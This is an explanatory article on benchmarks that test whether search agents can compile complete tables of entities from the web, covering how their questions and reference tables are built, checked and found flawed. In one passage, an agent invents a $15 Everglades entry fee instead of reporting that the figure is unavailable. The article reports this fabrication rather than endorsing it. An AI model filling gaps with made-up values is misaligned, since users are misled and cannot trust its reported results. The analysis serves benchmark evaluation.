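# Web benchmarks that require agents to compile complete tables of qualifying entities

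## What a table-compilation task asks of an agent

Table-compilation benchmarks test whether an AI system can search the web and return a table of every entity that fits a description, with the same few facts about each. In one task, a student who wants to begin a full-time master's programme in civil engineering in 2026 asks for the minimum grade point average (GPA) for admission at the Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight universities in Australia. Each group has eight members, so the table should have sixteen rows, with columns for country, university, alliance and minimum GPA. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) uses this request to define a task format that later benchmarks have adopted.

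The work calls for little ingenuity. A person would open sixteen admissions pages, look for a minimum GPA on each and copy it down. The task is less mechanical when a university publishes no minimum, in which case the instructions ask for the phrase "no minimum GPA specified". Entering that phrase responsibly requires looking in the right place and being fairly sure that there is no minimum to find.

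The benchmarks test search agents, which are language models with access to tools. The model writes a search query, a program runs it and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then opens a page, searches again or writes its answer. Wong and colleagues gave their agents two tools. One sent queries to Bing and returned a list of pages with short summaries. The other opened a link to a web page or PDF and summarised whatever matched a description the agent supplied. Such an agent therefore works largely from summaries, and a single agent has to fit everything it gathers into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. This is manageable for sixteen universities, but the full answer to another task in the same benchmark has 533 rows. That task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, tour name, country,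 city and venue.

### Finding the rows and filling the cells

A WideSearch task is a pair (*Q*, *S*), where *Q* is a question in ordinary language and *S* = {*C*₁, …, *C*ₘ} is a schema of *m* column headings. *Q* describes a set of entities *E* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}. The agent receives *Q* and *S*, but not *E* or *n*, and must return a table of *n* rows and *m* columns in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the value of *C*ⱼ for the entity *e*ᵢ. The evaluators then compare this table with a reference table that they prepared and verified beforehand.

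A key column identifies the row, as the university's name does in the GPA task, and the remaining columns are attributes, whose values the agent must supply for each entity. Once the agent knows the university, it also knows the country and alliance, so only the 16 GPA cells of the table's 64 need a separate search. In some tasks, identifying a row takes more than one column. In one *Ko-WideSearch* task (Jeong, 2026), the agent must list the elected head of every Korean metropolitan province in both the seventh and eighth local elections, along with details such as party, turnout and the winner's age. The key is the combination of province and election, which gives 17 × 2 = 34 rows, so an agent that overlooks one province misses two rows.

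Wong and colleagues split the work into identifying the entity set and filling the attributes. In the GPA task, the first part is much easier than the second, since anyone can look up the members of the Ivy League and the name "Group of Eight" includes the number of members. The two parts are more balanced in Jeong's request for every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet size. There are nine such airlines, and the table is wrong if the agent omits the small carrier Aero K or invents a tenth. Even with the right nine names, the agent must find the fleet sizes elsewhere, because the page that lists the airlines does not give them.

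Sometimes an agent must look up entities' attributes to decide which entities belong in the table. A financial analyst, for example, may want all companies in a sector that meet certain revenue and growth criteria. The agent must then look up the revenue and growth of companies that won't appear in the table, so the number of cells in the finished table understates the amount of searching, possibly by a lot.

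An agent can also notice a missing value more easily than a missing row. Suppose the agent has listed all sixteen universities but found no figure for the University of Melbourne. The empty cell in its draft shows where more searching is needed. If the agent had never listed the University of Melbourne, the draft would have fifteen complete rows and no sign of a gap. The agent could check each row against the university's own admissions page and find all fifteen correct without discovering that a sixteenth was missing. Search engines also don't indicate when their results have covered every qualifying entity.

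*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of 900 questions, many of which ask for a complete list. The paper treats deciding when a search is finished "without an explicit termination signal" as a problem of its own, in which the agent must tell "I have not found it yet" apart from "it does not exist".

An agent can find indirect evidence that its table is complete. A source may give a total, or an official body may publish a list. Some questions have a closed pool of candidates. One in DeepSearchQA asks for countries with between one and two million people that also meet thresholds for life expectancy and measles immunisation, so an agent can test each country on the World Bank's list. If none of these is available, an agent can keep searching until no new names come up. This method is the weakest because similarly worded queries tend to return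 the same well-known entities and miss the obscure ones, however many queries the agent runs.

An agent can stop too early and miss items, or go on too long and add items that do not belong. Both errors were similarly common in the results that Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, which had the top score, returned exactly the right answer on 66% of questions and nothing correct on 10%. On another 10%, it found every correct item but also included something extra. On the remaining 14% or so, it found some of the correct items and missed others.

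It is less clear that the extra items come from not knowing when to stop. One case that the paper classifies as "stopping criterion failure" is a question about which botanists with papers in an Oxford library never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but did not remove those who had held the post. That looks more like a failure to apply a condition than a failure to stop. Because the benchmark scores only final answers, its scores do not show how much of the excess comes from each cause.

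Duplicates can also make the row count wrong. An agent that finds "ANU" on one page and "Australian National University" on another has to recognise that both names refer to the same university, or it will list the university twice.

### Wide search, deep search and report writing

The GPA task is an example of wide search, in which each fact is easy to find on its own but collecting many of them completely and correctly is hard. In deep search, the hard part is finding one well-hidden fact through several steps of search and reasoning. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with electric cars. A deep question asks for the best-selling model of whichever maker had the highest month-on-month sales growth in August 2025, so the agent has to identify the maker before it can look for the car. A wide question asks for the three best-selling new electric cars of the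 Chinese maker Geely, with price and range. Because the question names the maker, the agent only has to collect the facts about its cars.

In a task that combines the two, the agent must find the ten Chinese makers with the highest growth that month and the three best-selling new cars of each, again with price and range. The agent cannot look up any of these thirty cars until it has ranked the makers.

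One comparison places benchmarks on two scales: width, the number of pieces of information to collect, and depth, the average number of search steps for each piece. GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general-purpose assistants, has one answer per question and takes an average of 7.73 steps to reach it. WideSearch takes an average of 1.24 steps to identify an entity but has about 451 pieces of information per table. These widths are useful for little beyond ranking benchmarks, because the WideSearch paper by Wong and colleagues reports averages of about 2,000 data points for its Chinese tasks and 940 for its English ones, roughly three times the 451 figure overall.

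The clues in a deep question usually let the agent test a candidate answer, and the agent has good reason to stop when a candidate fits them all. In wide search, the agent can test each row this way but not the table as a whole. Small error rates also add up. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of the sixteen GPA figures right, and the errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right about 44% of the time. Under the same assumption, an agent with 99% reliability per row on the 533 concerts would have less than a 1% chance of producing a perfect table. Real errors are not independent, since one bad source can spoil many rows at once, but the arithmetic shows why a full table can be hard to get right even when each row is easy.

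Wong and colleagues rate deep search as very hard for humans and wide search as only moderately hard, describing the latter as "straightforward but repetitive". On their benchmark's project page, they call wide-search tasks "not hard, just huge" and report that people needed an average of 2.3 hours and more than 44 web pages per task.

Compiling a table also differs from writing a report. Several companies sell "deep research" products that read widely on a topic and write a long account of it. Evaluators judge such a report on its logic, depth and insight, which are more subjective than a GPA requirement, whereas they can compare a table with a reference cell by cell. When Wong and colleagues tried some of these products on WideSearch, they often got a long report with several tables rather than the one table they had asked for. They tested the ordinary web-browsing modes of commercial assistants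 instead.

The labels overlap. DeepSearchQA has "deep" in its name, and its questions are chains of dependent steps, but many of its answers are lists that must be complete.

### From list questions to tables on the live web

Questions with many answers long predate search agents. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included them in its question-answering contest in 2003 and 2004. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives "List the names of chewing gums" as an example, and describes a list question as shorthand for asking the same factual question several times. The 2004 contest scored 55 list questions, which had an average of 8.8 correct answers each. All answers had to come from a fixed collection of English news articles. The organisers combined the correct answers that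 the human assessor found while writing each question with those that any competing system returned, so an answer that nobody found did not count as missing.

*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), from Tel Aviv University, is a much larger benchmark of list questions. It has more than 60,000 training questions and 2,000 for development and testing, such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" Every question has at least five answers, and the average is about thirteen. The source is again a fixed collection, a copy of Wikipedia from August 2021 split into passages of around 100 words.

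The question-answering systems of the time worked in two stages. A retriever ranked passages by relevance, and a reader produced answers from the top *K*. That design suits a question whose answer is in one passage, but on a list question the reader misses any answer that appears only in passages ranked below *K*. One of the readers that Amouyal and colleagues tested could handle fifty passages. With a standard keyword-based retriever, the top fifty contained only 46.6% of the answers, and the top 200 contained 61.0%. The best system reached an F1 of 32.8 out of 100, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system returned). Retrieval was not the only obstacle, because the fifty-passage reader's recall was still only 47.5% when it was given only the relevant passages.

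QAMPARI's reference lists were also incomplete. One author spent up to twelve minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for correct answers that the lists had missed, and found at least one for 70% of the questions, with an average of about three and a maximum of sixteen. Adding these answers did not change the ranking of the systems, so the benchmark remained usable for comparisons. However, some of the answers it marked as wrong were right, and twelve minutes per question is too little to find out how many.

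Part of QAMPARI came from Wikipedia tables with titles of the form "List of X". QAMPARI used software to pick out each table's key column and turned its entries into the answer to a list question. In current benchmarks, the agent does the reverse, building a table from a question and column headings. In other research, models answered questions about tables they were given, whereas the agent must now produce the table, as Jeong puts it.

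Moving to the live web removed the limit of the two-stage design, since an agent can follow one query with another for as long as its budget and context window allow. It also removed the fixed collection that defined a complete answer. In TREC, the correct answer to a list question was, by definition, every distinct answer in the news archive. On the open web, pages change and sources contradict one another, so benchmark makers have to pin questions to dates and choose sets that are closed and stable. The questions may have changed too. Amouyal and colleagues noted that people seldom ask search systems list questions, and suspected that people mostly ask what they expect current technology to answer.

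Three benchmarks now define this kind of test. WideSearch, released by Wong and colleagues at ByteDance Seed in August 2025, has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which annotators developed by hand from real user queries. DeepWideSearch, released by Lan and colleagues at Alibaba in October 2025, has 220 questions adapted from existing benchmarks. The agent must first identify an entity from a description in the question, then compile the table. Ko-WideSearch, published by Jeong at the Korean company Upstage AI in June 2026, has 228 tables on Korean subjects, from television seasons to royal dynasties. An automated pipeline built and checked them.

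## Writing the questions and reference tables by hand

People did nearly all the work of making WideSearch. Each of its 200 tasks consists of a question, a reference table and a rule for comparing each column. The quality of these tables also matters for DeepWideSearch, because 135 of its 220 questions reuse them.

The tasks had to meet six conditions. Each task had to require many separate facts about many entities, which ruled out questions that a single line of inquiry would answer. Its answer had to stay the same over time and not depend on the asker's country, politics or culture. A checker had to be able to mark each fact right or wrong. The facts had to be public and findable with an ordinary search engine, but go beyond what a model could recall from its training. Finally, the tasks as a set had to cover many fields. Wong and colleagues describe them as balanced across 18 topics,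 but note in an appendix that the number of tasks per topic is uneven.

Real questions do not fit the second condition well, since people often look something up because it changes. The student applying for civil engineering in 2026 wants the current minimum GPA, which a university may change the year after.

### The five stages

Many of the users' questions were vague, so in the first stage annotators picked the promising ones and rewrote them as unambiguous tasks. In one of the Chinese tasks that Wong and colleagues published, a film researcher wants the five films with the highest domestic box office in China and in the United States for each year from 2020 to 2024, which makes 50 rows. A film that opens in the last days of December could be counted in either year, so the finished question assigns it to the following year if most of its takings came then. The question also specifies the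 currency, the unit and the number of decimal places.

Rewriting a question makes it less likely to have two defensible answers, but annotators can fix only the ambiguities they notice. It also makes the tasks differ somewhat from what users typed. The tasks reflect real needs, but they are not a representative sample of what people ask, because the annotators kept only questions that could be answered with a large, checkable table.

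In the second stage, an annotator searched for answers to each question until the table seemed complete. The annotator logged the total time, the number of search queries, the keywords in each query and the number of different pages consulted. This procedure guards against reference tables based on a quick search, and a later filter used the logged measurements.

The weakness of compiling tables by hand is that a missing row is hard to notice, which is also a problem for agents. Wong and colleagues write that several annotators searched, revised and cross-checked over several rounds, but do not say how they cross-checked. An annotator who compiles the list again from scratch has a fair chance of finding a row that the first one missed, while one who only checks the existing rows does not. Even independent annotators can make the same mistake if they rely on the same list page.

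In the third stage, Wong and colleagues tested each question on several powerful models without search tools and discarded it if any model answered completely and correctly from memory. The labor-intensive annotation came first because checking whether an answer is complete requires a reference table.

The filter works well on questions with short, famous answers. It rarely removes tasks with large tables, because a model that reproduced 530 of 533 rows from memory would still fail and the task would stay in the benchmark. Lan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools on the 135 questions they had converted from WideSearch. The models got the whole table right only about 1% of the time, but their average F1 over single cells was 38 out of 100, even though the conversion had disguised the entity each question was about. Some of an agent's partial credit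 on WideSearch may therefore come from memory. The filter also used models available in 2025, and newer ones may have memorized more of the answers.

In the fourth stage, Wong and colleagues used the annotators' logs to discard any task that had taken less than 10 minutes or fewer than 10 different pages. They wanted to exclude tasks that amount to copying one page. But the log records what one annotator did, which may be more than the task required. For example, one task in the benchmark calls for the World Bank's annual growth figures for every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024. An annotator who looks up each country separately will easily visit more than 10 pages, though a single table from the World Bank's data portal may be enough.

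Wong and colleagues do not report how many questions either filter removed, so the filters' effect is hard to judge. Both limits are low compared with the remaining tasks, which took people more than two hours on average.

In the fifth stage, Wong and colleagues checked the scoring. For each remaining task, they collected an answer from a commercial search agent and scored it twice, once with their automatic system and once with human experts. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, they revised the task or its reference table and repeated the comparison. This catches cases where the automatic system marks a good answer wrong, such as when the reference table has a different spelling of a name.

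It is a much weaker check on the facts. If the experts mark an answer against the reference table, they will agree with the automatic system even where the table is wrong. They worked this way in a later test of the scoring on 200 answers, and may have done so here. Checking one answer per task also tests only the rows that the agent returned. Wong and colleagues do not define the similarity, but if it means the share of cells on which the two scorings agree, a table with 2,000 cells could pass at 95% with 100 cells in dispute. One of those cells is enough to fail an otherwise perfect answer on the benchmark's main measure, whole-table success, which requires every row and cell to be right and nothing to be extra.

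### The concert task

In the most detailed example that Wong and colleagues print, the agent must list Taylor Swift's concerts in chronological order, with one row per show. The reference table begins with the Fearless Tour in Brisbane on 4 February 2010 and ends with the Eras Tour in Vancouver on 8 December 2024. It has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells, which makes the task one of the eight largest in English.

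The key column is the date. None of the other columns could identify a row, because Swift often played the same venue on consecutive nights. The last two rows of the table, for 7 and 8 December 2024, differ only in the date. The date identifies a row as long as she never gave two tour concerts on one day. The question forbids date ranges because a row for "7–8 December" would merge two concerts and match neither. An agent that gets a date wrong is penalised twice, once for the concert it missed and once for listing a concert that never took place.

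The task mostly fits the six conditions. The concerts are past public events, and the period ends on 1 May 2025, almost five months after the last show, so the list will not grow. Filling the 2,665 cells also takes less work than looking up each one separately, because the city determines the country, the date usually determines the tour, and a page that lists one tour's dates may supply all five columns for a hundred rows or more. The hard parts are finding a complete list for every tour and copying 533 rows without a mistake.

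Even this table has weaknesses. The reference gives the venue in Sydney in February 2010 as "Acer Arena", which is now called Qudos Bank Arena. An agent that uses the new name will probably get credit, because a language model compares the venues and may accept another name for the same place. The tour name, however, must match exactly. The reference has "Fearless Tour" without an article but "The Eras Tour" with one, and neither name appears in the question. The clean-up that Wong and colleagues describe removes stray spaces and standardises special characters but would not add a missing article, so an agent that wrote "Eras Tour" would apparently lose every row of that tour.

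### How large the tasks are

To measure the effort involved, Wong and colleagues recruited 30 people and gave them 100 of the tasks, 50 in each language. Two people did each task independently, with no time limit and any search tools they liked, and only the more accurate person's record counted. The mean time was 2.33 hours, with little difference between English (2.29) and Chinese (2.37). The mean number of pages was 44.1 (39.5 for English tasks and 48.7 for Chinese).

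The two-person rule keeps careless attempts out of the averages, but the remaining attempts can still contain errors. In a separate test, people working alone got only a fifth of their tables entirely right. The averages therefore describe the better of two good-faith attempts, which may have been slower than usual if the more accurate person was also more careful. The page count includes pages that people opened to check facts they already had, so an efficient searcher could need fewer.

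Wong and colleagues also give the distribution of table sizes across all 200 tasks, where size means rows multiplied by columns.

| Cells in the reference table | English tasks | Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 100–1,000 | 77 | 59 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 13 | 17 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 5 | 9 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 0 | 7 |
| More than 5,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 938.6 | 2,001.2 |

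The two means give an overall average of about 1,470 cells. Lan and colleagues report 450.67, although they also multiply rows by columns. The two figures cannot both be right for the same 200 tables, because even if every table were at the bottom of its range, the average would be 457 cells for English, 1,049 for Chinese and 753 overall.

Lan and colleagues may have counted a different set of tables. They credit WideSearch with 14 topics and an average of 12.8 tasks per topic, or about 179 tasks. Wong and colleagues call their distribution "projected", so they may have estimated it before the tables were final. The smaller figure is plausible as the size of a typical table, since 138 of the 200 have fewer than 1,000 cells and a few very large ones raise the mean. Counting the rows and columns in the 200 published answer files would resolve the discrepancy.

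Whichever figure is right, the number of cells is a poor measure of how much searching a task requires. If the 100 tasks in the study were typical, people would have filled 1,470 cells in 2.33 hours, or more than ten a minute, while also searching and checking. They can only have done that by copying whole blocks from existing lists. A table's shape may be a better guide to its difficulty. Jeong, who compared Ko-WideSearch with the earlier WideSearch, reports that WideSearch tables have a median of six columns and that 35% of them have a two-part key.

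### Wrong and outdated reference tables

A reference table can contain errors from the start, because an annotator may miss a row, copy a figure from the wrong line or trust a mistaken source. Even a low error rate matters when a single mismatched cell means failure. If each cell had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, a table of 451 cells would be free of errors about 64% of the time, and the concert table only about 7% of the time. In the remaining cases, an agent with a perfect answer would fail. Real errors tend to cluster, so more tables would be error-free at the same error rate, but a reference still has to be extremely accurate for whole-table success to measure only the agent's performance.

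Nobody appears to have published an audit of the WideSearch tables, so their error rate is unknown. Audits of other benchmarks have found error rates above 0.1%. *VL-DocIR* (2026) tests whether a system can find the right pages in long documents. A human audit found problems in 54 of 800 entries (6.75%) before corrections, and in 11.5% of entries whose evidence was spread over several documents. The audit covered questions and evidence pages rather than table cells, so its rates do not carry over directly. But some of the consequences do, because wrong or unnecessary pages in the reference could make an all-or-nothing completeness score mark a good result as incomplete. Amouyal and colleagues had also found that QAMPARI's reference lists were incomplete.

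Lists are also hard to correct afterwards. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a test of questions about long documents, looked for errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the reference, incorrectly. This method finds errors efficiently but doesn't measure the overall error rate. Questions that required counting or listing were the hardest to correct. In about 95 such cases, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer, but the revisers could not prove the reference wrong and left it unchanged. A similar review of WideSearch would face this difficulty on every task, since each one requires a complete list.

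There is little public record of corrections to WideSearch. Wong and colleagues' code repository had no open issue reports on 11 August 2025, but it was only a week old. Their project page lists no corrections. Their abstract still described 200 tasks and the same five-stage process when the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

At least one task nevertheless exists in two versions. In the dataset description by Wong and colleagues, the first English task comes from a parent whose son is about to apply to university. The parent wants the top five universities in each of five subject areas, with their rankings, home pages, application deadlines and fees. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, loads a copy of the data by Wong and colleagues in which the son is applying "in 2025 for postgraduates". The reference table in that copy gives Cambridge's deadline as 15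 October, which is the undergraduate deadline. Cambridge's postgraduate deadlines vary by course. The revised question and the reference table therefore seem to disagree, and an agent that correctly gave a postgraduate deadline could have the row marked wrong. Teams that load different copies would also give their agents different questions under the same task number.

The same task shows how a table can go out of date. The question names the 2025 editions of the rankings, so those columns are fixed, but in the first version it gives no year for the application deadlines. The scoring rule requires the right month and day, and the reference table lists 6 January for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the university moves its deadline by a day in a later year, an agent that reads the current admissions page will get that cell wrong, and therefore the whole table.

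Naming a year does not always keep the answer fixed. The World Bank revises past growth rates as countries update their national accounts, so a figure for 2024 can differ between editions of the data. The film task requires cumulative box office, which rises if a film returns to cinemas. For this task, the scoring rule in Wong and colleagues' dataset description allows a difference of 10%, enough to cover a modest re-release.

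Information can also become available after an annotator has looked for it. One task includes the entrance fees for US national parks in June 2025. Wong and colleagues describe an agent that found no fee for the Everglades and made up a figure of $15 instead of reporting that the information was unavailable. The actual fee was on record by the end of that June. If the reference table still lists it as unavailable, an agent that finds the real fee will lose marks.

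An answer can stay true after the evidence for it disappears, as when a university replaces its 2026 admission requirements with those for 2027. An agent may then be unable to find the value that the reference table lists. Later benchmarks try to keep answers from going out of date by putting dates in the questions. Lan and colleagues add timestamps, and Jeong ties attributes that change to a stated date, such as June 2026. A date makes clear which value is correct but does not preserve the page. Checking which answers are still true and findable requires repeating the searches, which would take about 466 hours for all 200 tables at the mean of 2.33 hours per task.

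## Making tasks by conversion and by automated construction

Two later benchmarks avoid much of this hand work. Lan and colleagues built DeepWideSearch by converting questions that other teams had written. Jeong built Ko-WideSearch by using language models to write the questions, compile the reference tables and check them.

### Converting existing questions

The first of the two conversions, Deep2Wide, turns a deep-search question into a request for a table about its answer. Most of the questions come from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark whose questions each have one short, hard-to-find answer. One question describes a Chinese athlete who was the first in his discipline to defend a title at a major competition and the first men's singles Olympic champion after his sport changed its rules. The answer is the badminton player Lin Dan. The converted task keeps the description and requires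 a table of his competition record from 2010 to 2020, with the date, tournament, level, event, result and match details.

Lan and colleagues sampled 80 Chinese questions and 20 English ones from BrowseComp, the benchmark that BrowseComp-ZH imitates. They dropped questions whose answer was a date or a number, because such answers offer little to tabulate, and ended up with 85 tasks. Annotators chose the columns and searched for the rows, which took about 30 minutes per task.

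Wide2Deep works in the other direction, replacing the name of the central entity in a WideSearch question with a puzzle. A language model picks out the entity, and a search agent reads official websites about it and writes a sub-question with that entity as its only answer. The agent is instructed to use two or three facts, none specific enough to identify the entity in one search, and to write a puzzle that takes at least three different pages to solve. It must also try three to five short searches and start again if any of them finds the entity. Claude Sonnet 4 then merges the puzzle into the original question, and one of seven annotators with master's-level training corrects the result. This took about 40 minutes per task. Of the 160 WideSearch questions used, 135 became finished tasks.

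The two conversions together took about 133 hours for 220 tasks, not counting discarded candidates, while compiling the 200 WideSearch tables once took roughly 466 hours. Much of the time saved comes from reusing tables, because 90 of the 133 hours went into rewording questions whose tables already existed.

Conversion can also introduce errors. In one published Deep2Wide task, physicist A earned his doctorate at 27 under physicist B, who won a Nobel Prize at 54 and died six years later. A won a prestigious international prize in 2023, and the agent must list the other scientists who received awards that year. The reference table lists the Nobel laureates of 2003 instead. The descriptions fit Lev Landau (B) and his student Alexei Abrikosov (A), who shared the physics prize in 2003 and died in 2017, so "2023" looks like a mistake for 2003. The table also includes Abrikosov himself and the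 novelist J. M. Coetzee, although the agent must list only other scientists.

An agent running on GPT-5 identified Landau, found no student of his who had won a major physics prize in 2023, and returned an empty table. That was the correct answer to the question as printed, although Lan and colleagues present it as an agent failing to reflect on a wrong path.

The other task printed with its full table has no cut-off date, even though every question was supposed to have one. It asks for the television dramas in which the singer Eason Chan has acted, so a new role would make the table incomplete.

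### Why the hidden names are easy to guess

Lan and colleagues found that the puzzles in Wide2Deep were much easier than the original deep-search questions. On average, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the agents built on them identified the hidden entity in 88.84% of attempts on Wide2Deep tasks and 33.29% on Deep2Wide tasks. The three models did about as well without search tools, at 90.12% and 31.77%, so they could usually solve the Wide2Deep puzzles without opening any of the three web pages each was meant to require.

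The number of search steps does not reflect this. Lan and colleagues report that identifying the entity takes an average of 4.55 steps in Wide2Deep and 3.22 in Deep2Wide. A person may well need those steps, but a model that already knows the entity can skip them.

The rest of the question can also reveal the hidden name, because the conversion replaces only the name. One task describes a company based in a Silicon Valley city named after an Italian saint, then asks for its flagship smartphones since 9 January 2007, the day Apple announced the iPhone. Another describes a volleyball player, then gives the exact dates of her two terms as head coach of the Chinese women's team. A third describes mathematics in abstract terms and later names two mathematics awards. In all three, an agent could identify the subject from the later details without solving the puzzle. These are only a few printed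 examples, so the share of the 135 tasks with this flaw is unknown.

A puzzle can even make the wide part of a task easier. One question that disguises China's national tourist resorts includes the clue that there are 85 of them. The agent then knows how many rows to find, which is normally one of the hardest things to establish.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks also tend to run in a different order. In both conversions, the agent solves one puzzle and then does an ordinary wide search. Their example of a real request is for pet-supply merchants in Thailand and Vietnam that opened after 2023 and whose sales grew by more than 50% in the first half of 2025. An agent has to gather a large pool of shops and then do a deep search for each one, checking its growth and, if it qualifies, finding a contact email and the founder's LinkedIn profile. *Table-as-Search* (2026), which proposes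 an agent that plans its search as a table to fill in, includes tests of this kind. In these tests, the agent first filters entities by criteria such as market, product category and pricing, then looks up details such as contact emails and executives' names.

### Building and checking tables by machine

Jeong gives a build agent a starting point such as a television season, a dynasty or a sports league. The agent can search the Korean web, open pages and find text in them. It must design a question about a closed, finite set, normally of 8 to 40 members, that has an authoritative complete list, and compile the reference table. It is instructed to mix column types, such as dates, numbers and names, and to include values spread over different pages. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash build and check the tables.

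Each table must then pass three checks. In the first, a model without web access tries to reproduce the table from memory. The pipeline rejects the table if the model recovers at least half the cells or if the result is inconclusive. This is stricter than the WideSearch filter, which discarded a task only if a model answered all of it correctly.

One of the published easy tasks should apparently have been rejected. The agent must list the eight planets with the year and discoverer of each, which makes 24 cells. A model that knows the planets' names and the usual years and discoverers given for Uranus and Neptune can fill 12 of them, and filling half should be enough for rejection.

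At the second gate, an agent from a different model family sees only the question and makes its own list of the set's members. The table passes if the F1 between the two lists is at least 0.7. At the third gate, another pass looks up every attribute again. The pipeline drops any column where the two sets of values agree less than 60% of the time, rewrites the question to match, and rejects the table if no attribute column is left.

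The third gate depends on how the pipeline compares values. Jeong found that a naive comparison dropped good columns when one source had "12,742 km" and the other "12742", or when one had a year and the other a full date. The final version allows for such differences.

Dropping disputed columns, which included volatile rankings and loosely defined roles, makes the reference more reliable. It also makes the benchmark easier than real work, because a user who needs one of those columns still has to deal with the disagreement.

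### What agreement between two agents shows

Jeong calls the agreement between the two lists a proxy for completeness, but the threshold is low enough that the reference can omit entities the second agent found. Suppose a set has 34 members, the build agent finds 19 of them, and the second agent finds all 34. The F1 between the lists is 2 × 19 / (19 + 34), or 0.72, so a table with 15 missing rows would pass. The lists for accepted tables may agree much more closely than that, but Jeong does not publish the distribution of F1 scores or describe a step that reconciles the two lists.

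A higher threshold would not catch an entity that both agents miss. If each agent had a 90% chance of finding any given member, and their misses were independent, both would miss a particular member 1% of the time. A set of 34 would have about a 71% chance of containing no member that both missed. In practice the misses are not independent, since an obscure entity is hard for every agent to find. For example, if the most prominent page on Korean low-cost airlines left out Aero K, both agents might copy the other eight names. Their lists would match, and the benchmark would later penalise any agent that correctly returned nine.

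Using different model families helps with errors that come from one model's memory or habits, but it does little about errors on web pages, because both agents search the same Korean web. Requiring an authoritative list is probably better protection. An agent can check against an official source that Korea has 17 metropolitan provinces and cities, without relying on another agent's answer.

Agreement between models is better evidence that a question is clear. If two unrelated models are given the same wording and return the same set of entities, they have probably interpreted the qualifying criteria in the same way.

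The gate also limits the benchmark to sets that agents can list fairly well, because a set on which two agents disagree badly never becomes a task. Jeong concludes that agents usually recover the members of a set but fail to complete their rows. The finding that they usually recover the members is partly a result of this selection.

Single cells have a similar problem. For the nine airlines, a column is kept if six of the nine values agree, which leaves up to three in dispute and no indication of which source is right. Jeong describes a native speaker's spot-check of completeness, clarity, accuracy and stability on a sample from each difficulty level, but gives no error rate. Jeong's label for the benchmark, "pipeline-verified", is a fair description.

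### Table width and two-part keys

An automated pipeline can make harder tasks on request. Jeong varies the number of columns and whether the key has one part or two. The provincial election task has a two-part key, province and election, and five attributes for each of its 34 rows, which makes 170 attribute cells. One attribute is age, which is not on the page with the election results, so the agent has to find it elsewhere.

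Easy tables have few columns and a one-part key. Medium tables are either wide or have a two-part key, and hard tables are both.

| Tier | Tables | Median columns | Two-part key | Median rows | Attribute cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 | 3 | 0% | 14 | 3,901 |
| Medium | 67 | 5 | 30% | 16 | 5,102 |
| Hard | 45 | 7 | 100% | 21 | 5,557 |

The settings do make the tasks harder, with the mean row F1 of twenty systems falling from 43.5 on easy tables to 23.4 on hard ones. Some of that fall occurs because wider tables have more cells to get right in each row, even if no single cell is harder to fill. If an agent fills each cell correctly 85% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets 72% of rows with two attributes fully correct but only 44% of rows with five.

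The tables are also much smaller than those in WideSearch. They average 64 attribute cells, and the longest has 46 rows, compared with 533 in the table of Taylor Swift concerts. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of whether an agent can keep track of hundreds of rows.

Of the 45 hard tables, 30 concern sports seasons. Jeong explains that compact season tables are the two-part tables the pipeline can build most reliably. Automated construction has this drawback in general, because a pipeline that keeps only what it can verify will produce more tables on subjects with tidy, well-documented lists.

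### Other benchmarks that ask for complete answers

Several teams have relied mainly on people. For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues had expert annotators write questions tied to a date or a fixed source. Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. When a reviewer disagreed with that answer, the team checked whether the answer, the reviewer or the question was wrong, and removed ambiguous questions. Reviewers, like agents, can all overlook the same obscure item, but a single disagreement here leads to an investigation, whereas in Ko-WideSearch it only lowers a score that may still be high enough to pass.

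In *GISA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to choosing an answer first and writing a question to fit it. They argue that this produces questions nobody would ask, some of which no ordinary search could solve. The objection applies to the BrowseComp questions behind Deep2Wide. A milder version could apply to Wide2Deep, whose tasks began as real requests but hide a name that a real user would have typed.

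For GISA, annotators browsed websites and wrote down questions that occurred to them, then checked that no single page had the complete answer. A count of South Korea's presidents was too easy to find, for instance, so they asked for a table of all the presidents and whether each had declared martial law. The benchmark has 373 questions, of which 253 require a table, and the tables average 46 items. Fifteen graduate students researched the answers with Google alone, ignoring its AI summaries, while a browser extension recorded their searches. Separate verifiers then checked each answer. If a correction needed evidence that was missing from the recorded search, the annotator had to redo the question. The process took more than an hour per question.

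AGGBench, the benchmark in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has 362 questions, such as how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop question answering. The answers must come from a fixed collection of research papers rather than the open web. A language model checks every passage against every question, and then people review the candidates it keeps. The team then adds unrelated documents to make the relevant passages harder to find.

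A fixed collection makes it possible to check completeness because it has a finite number of passages. But the human reviewers see only the cases that the model did not filter out. They changed about 10% of the model's labels, which suggests that the model also discarded some correct answers that the reviewers never saw.

### When the answers are online

All the facts in these benchmarks have to be online for agents to find them. But if a benchmark's makers also post the compiled reference table, an agent with a search engine may find and copy it, and later models may learn it in training.

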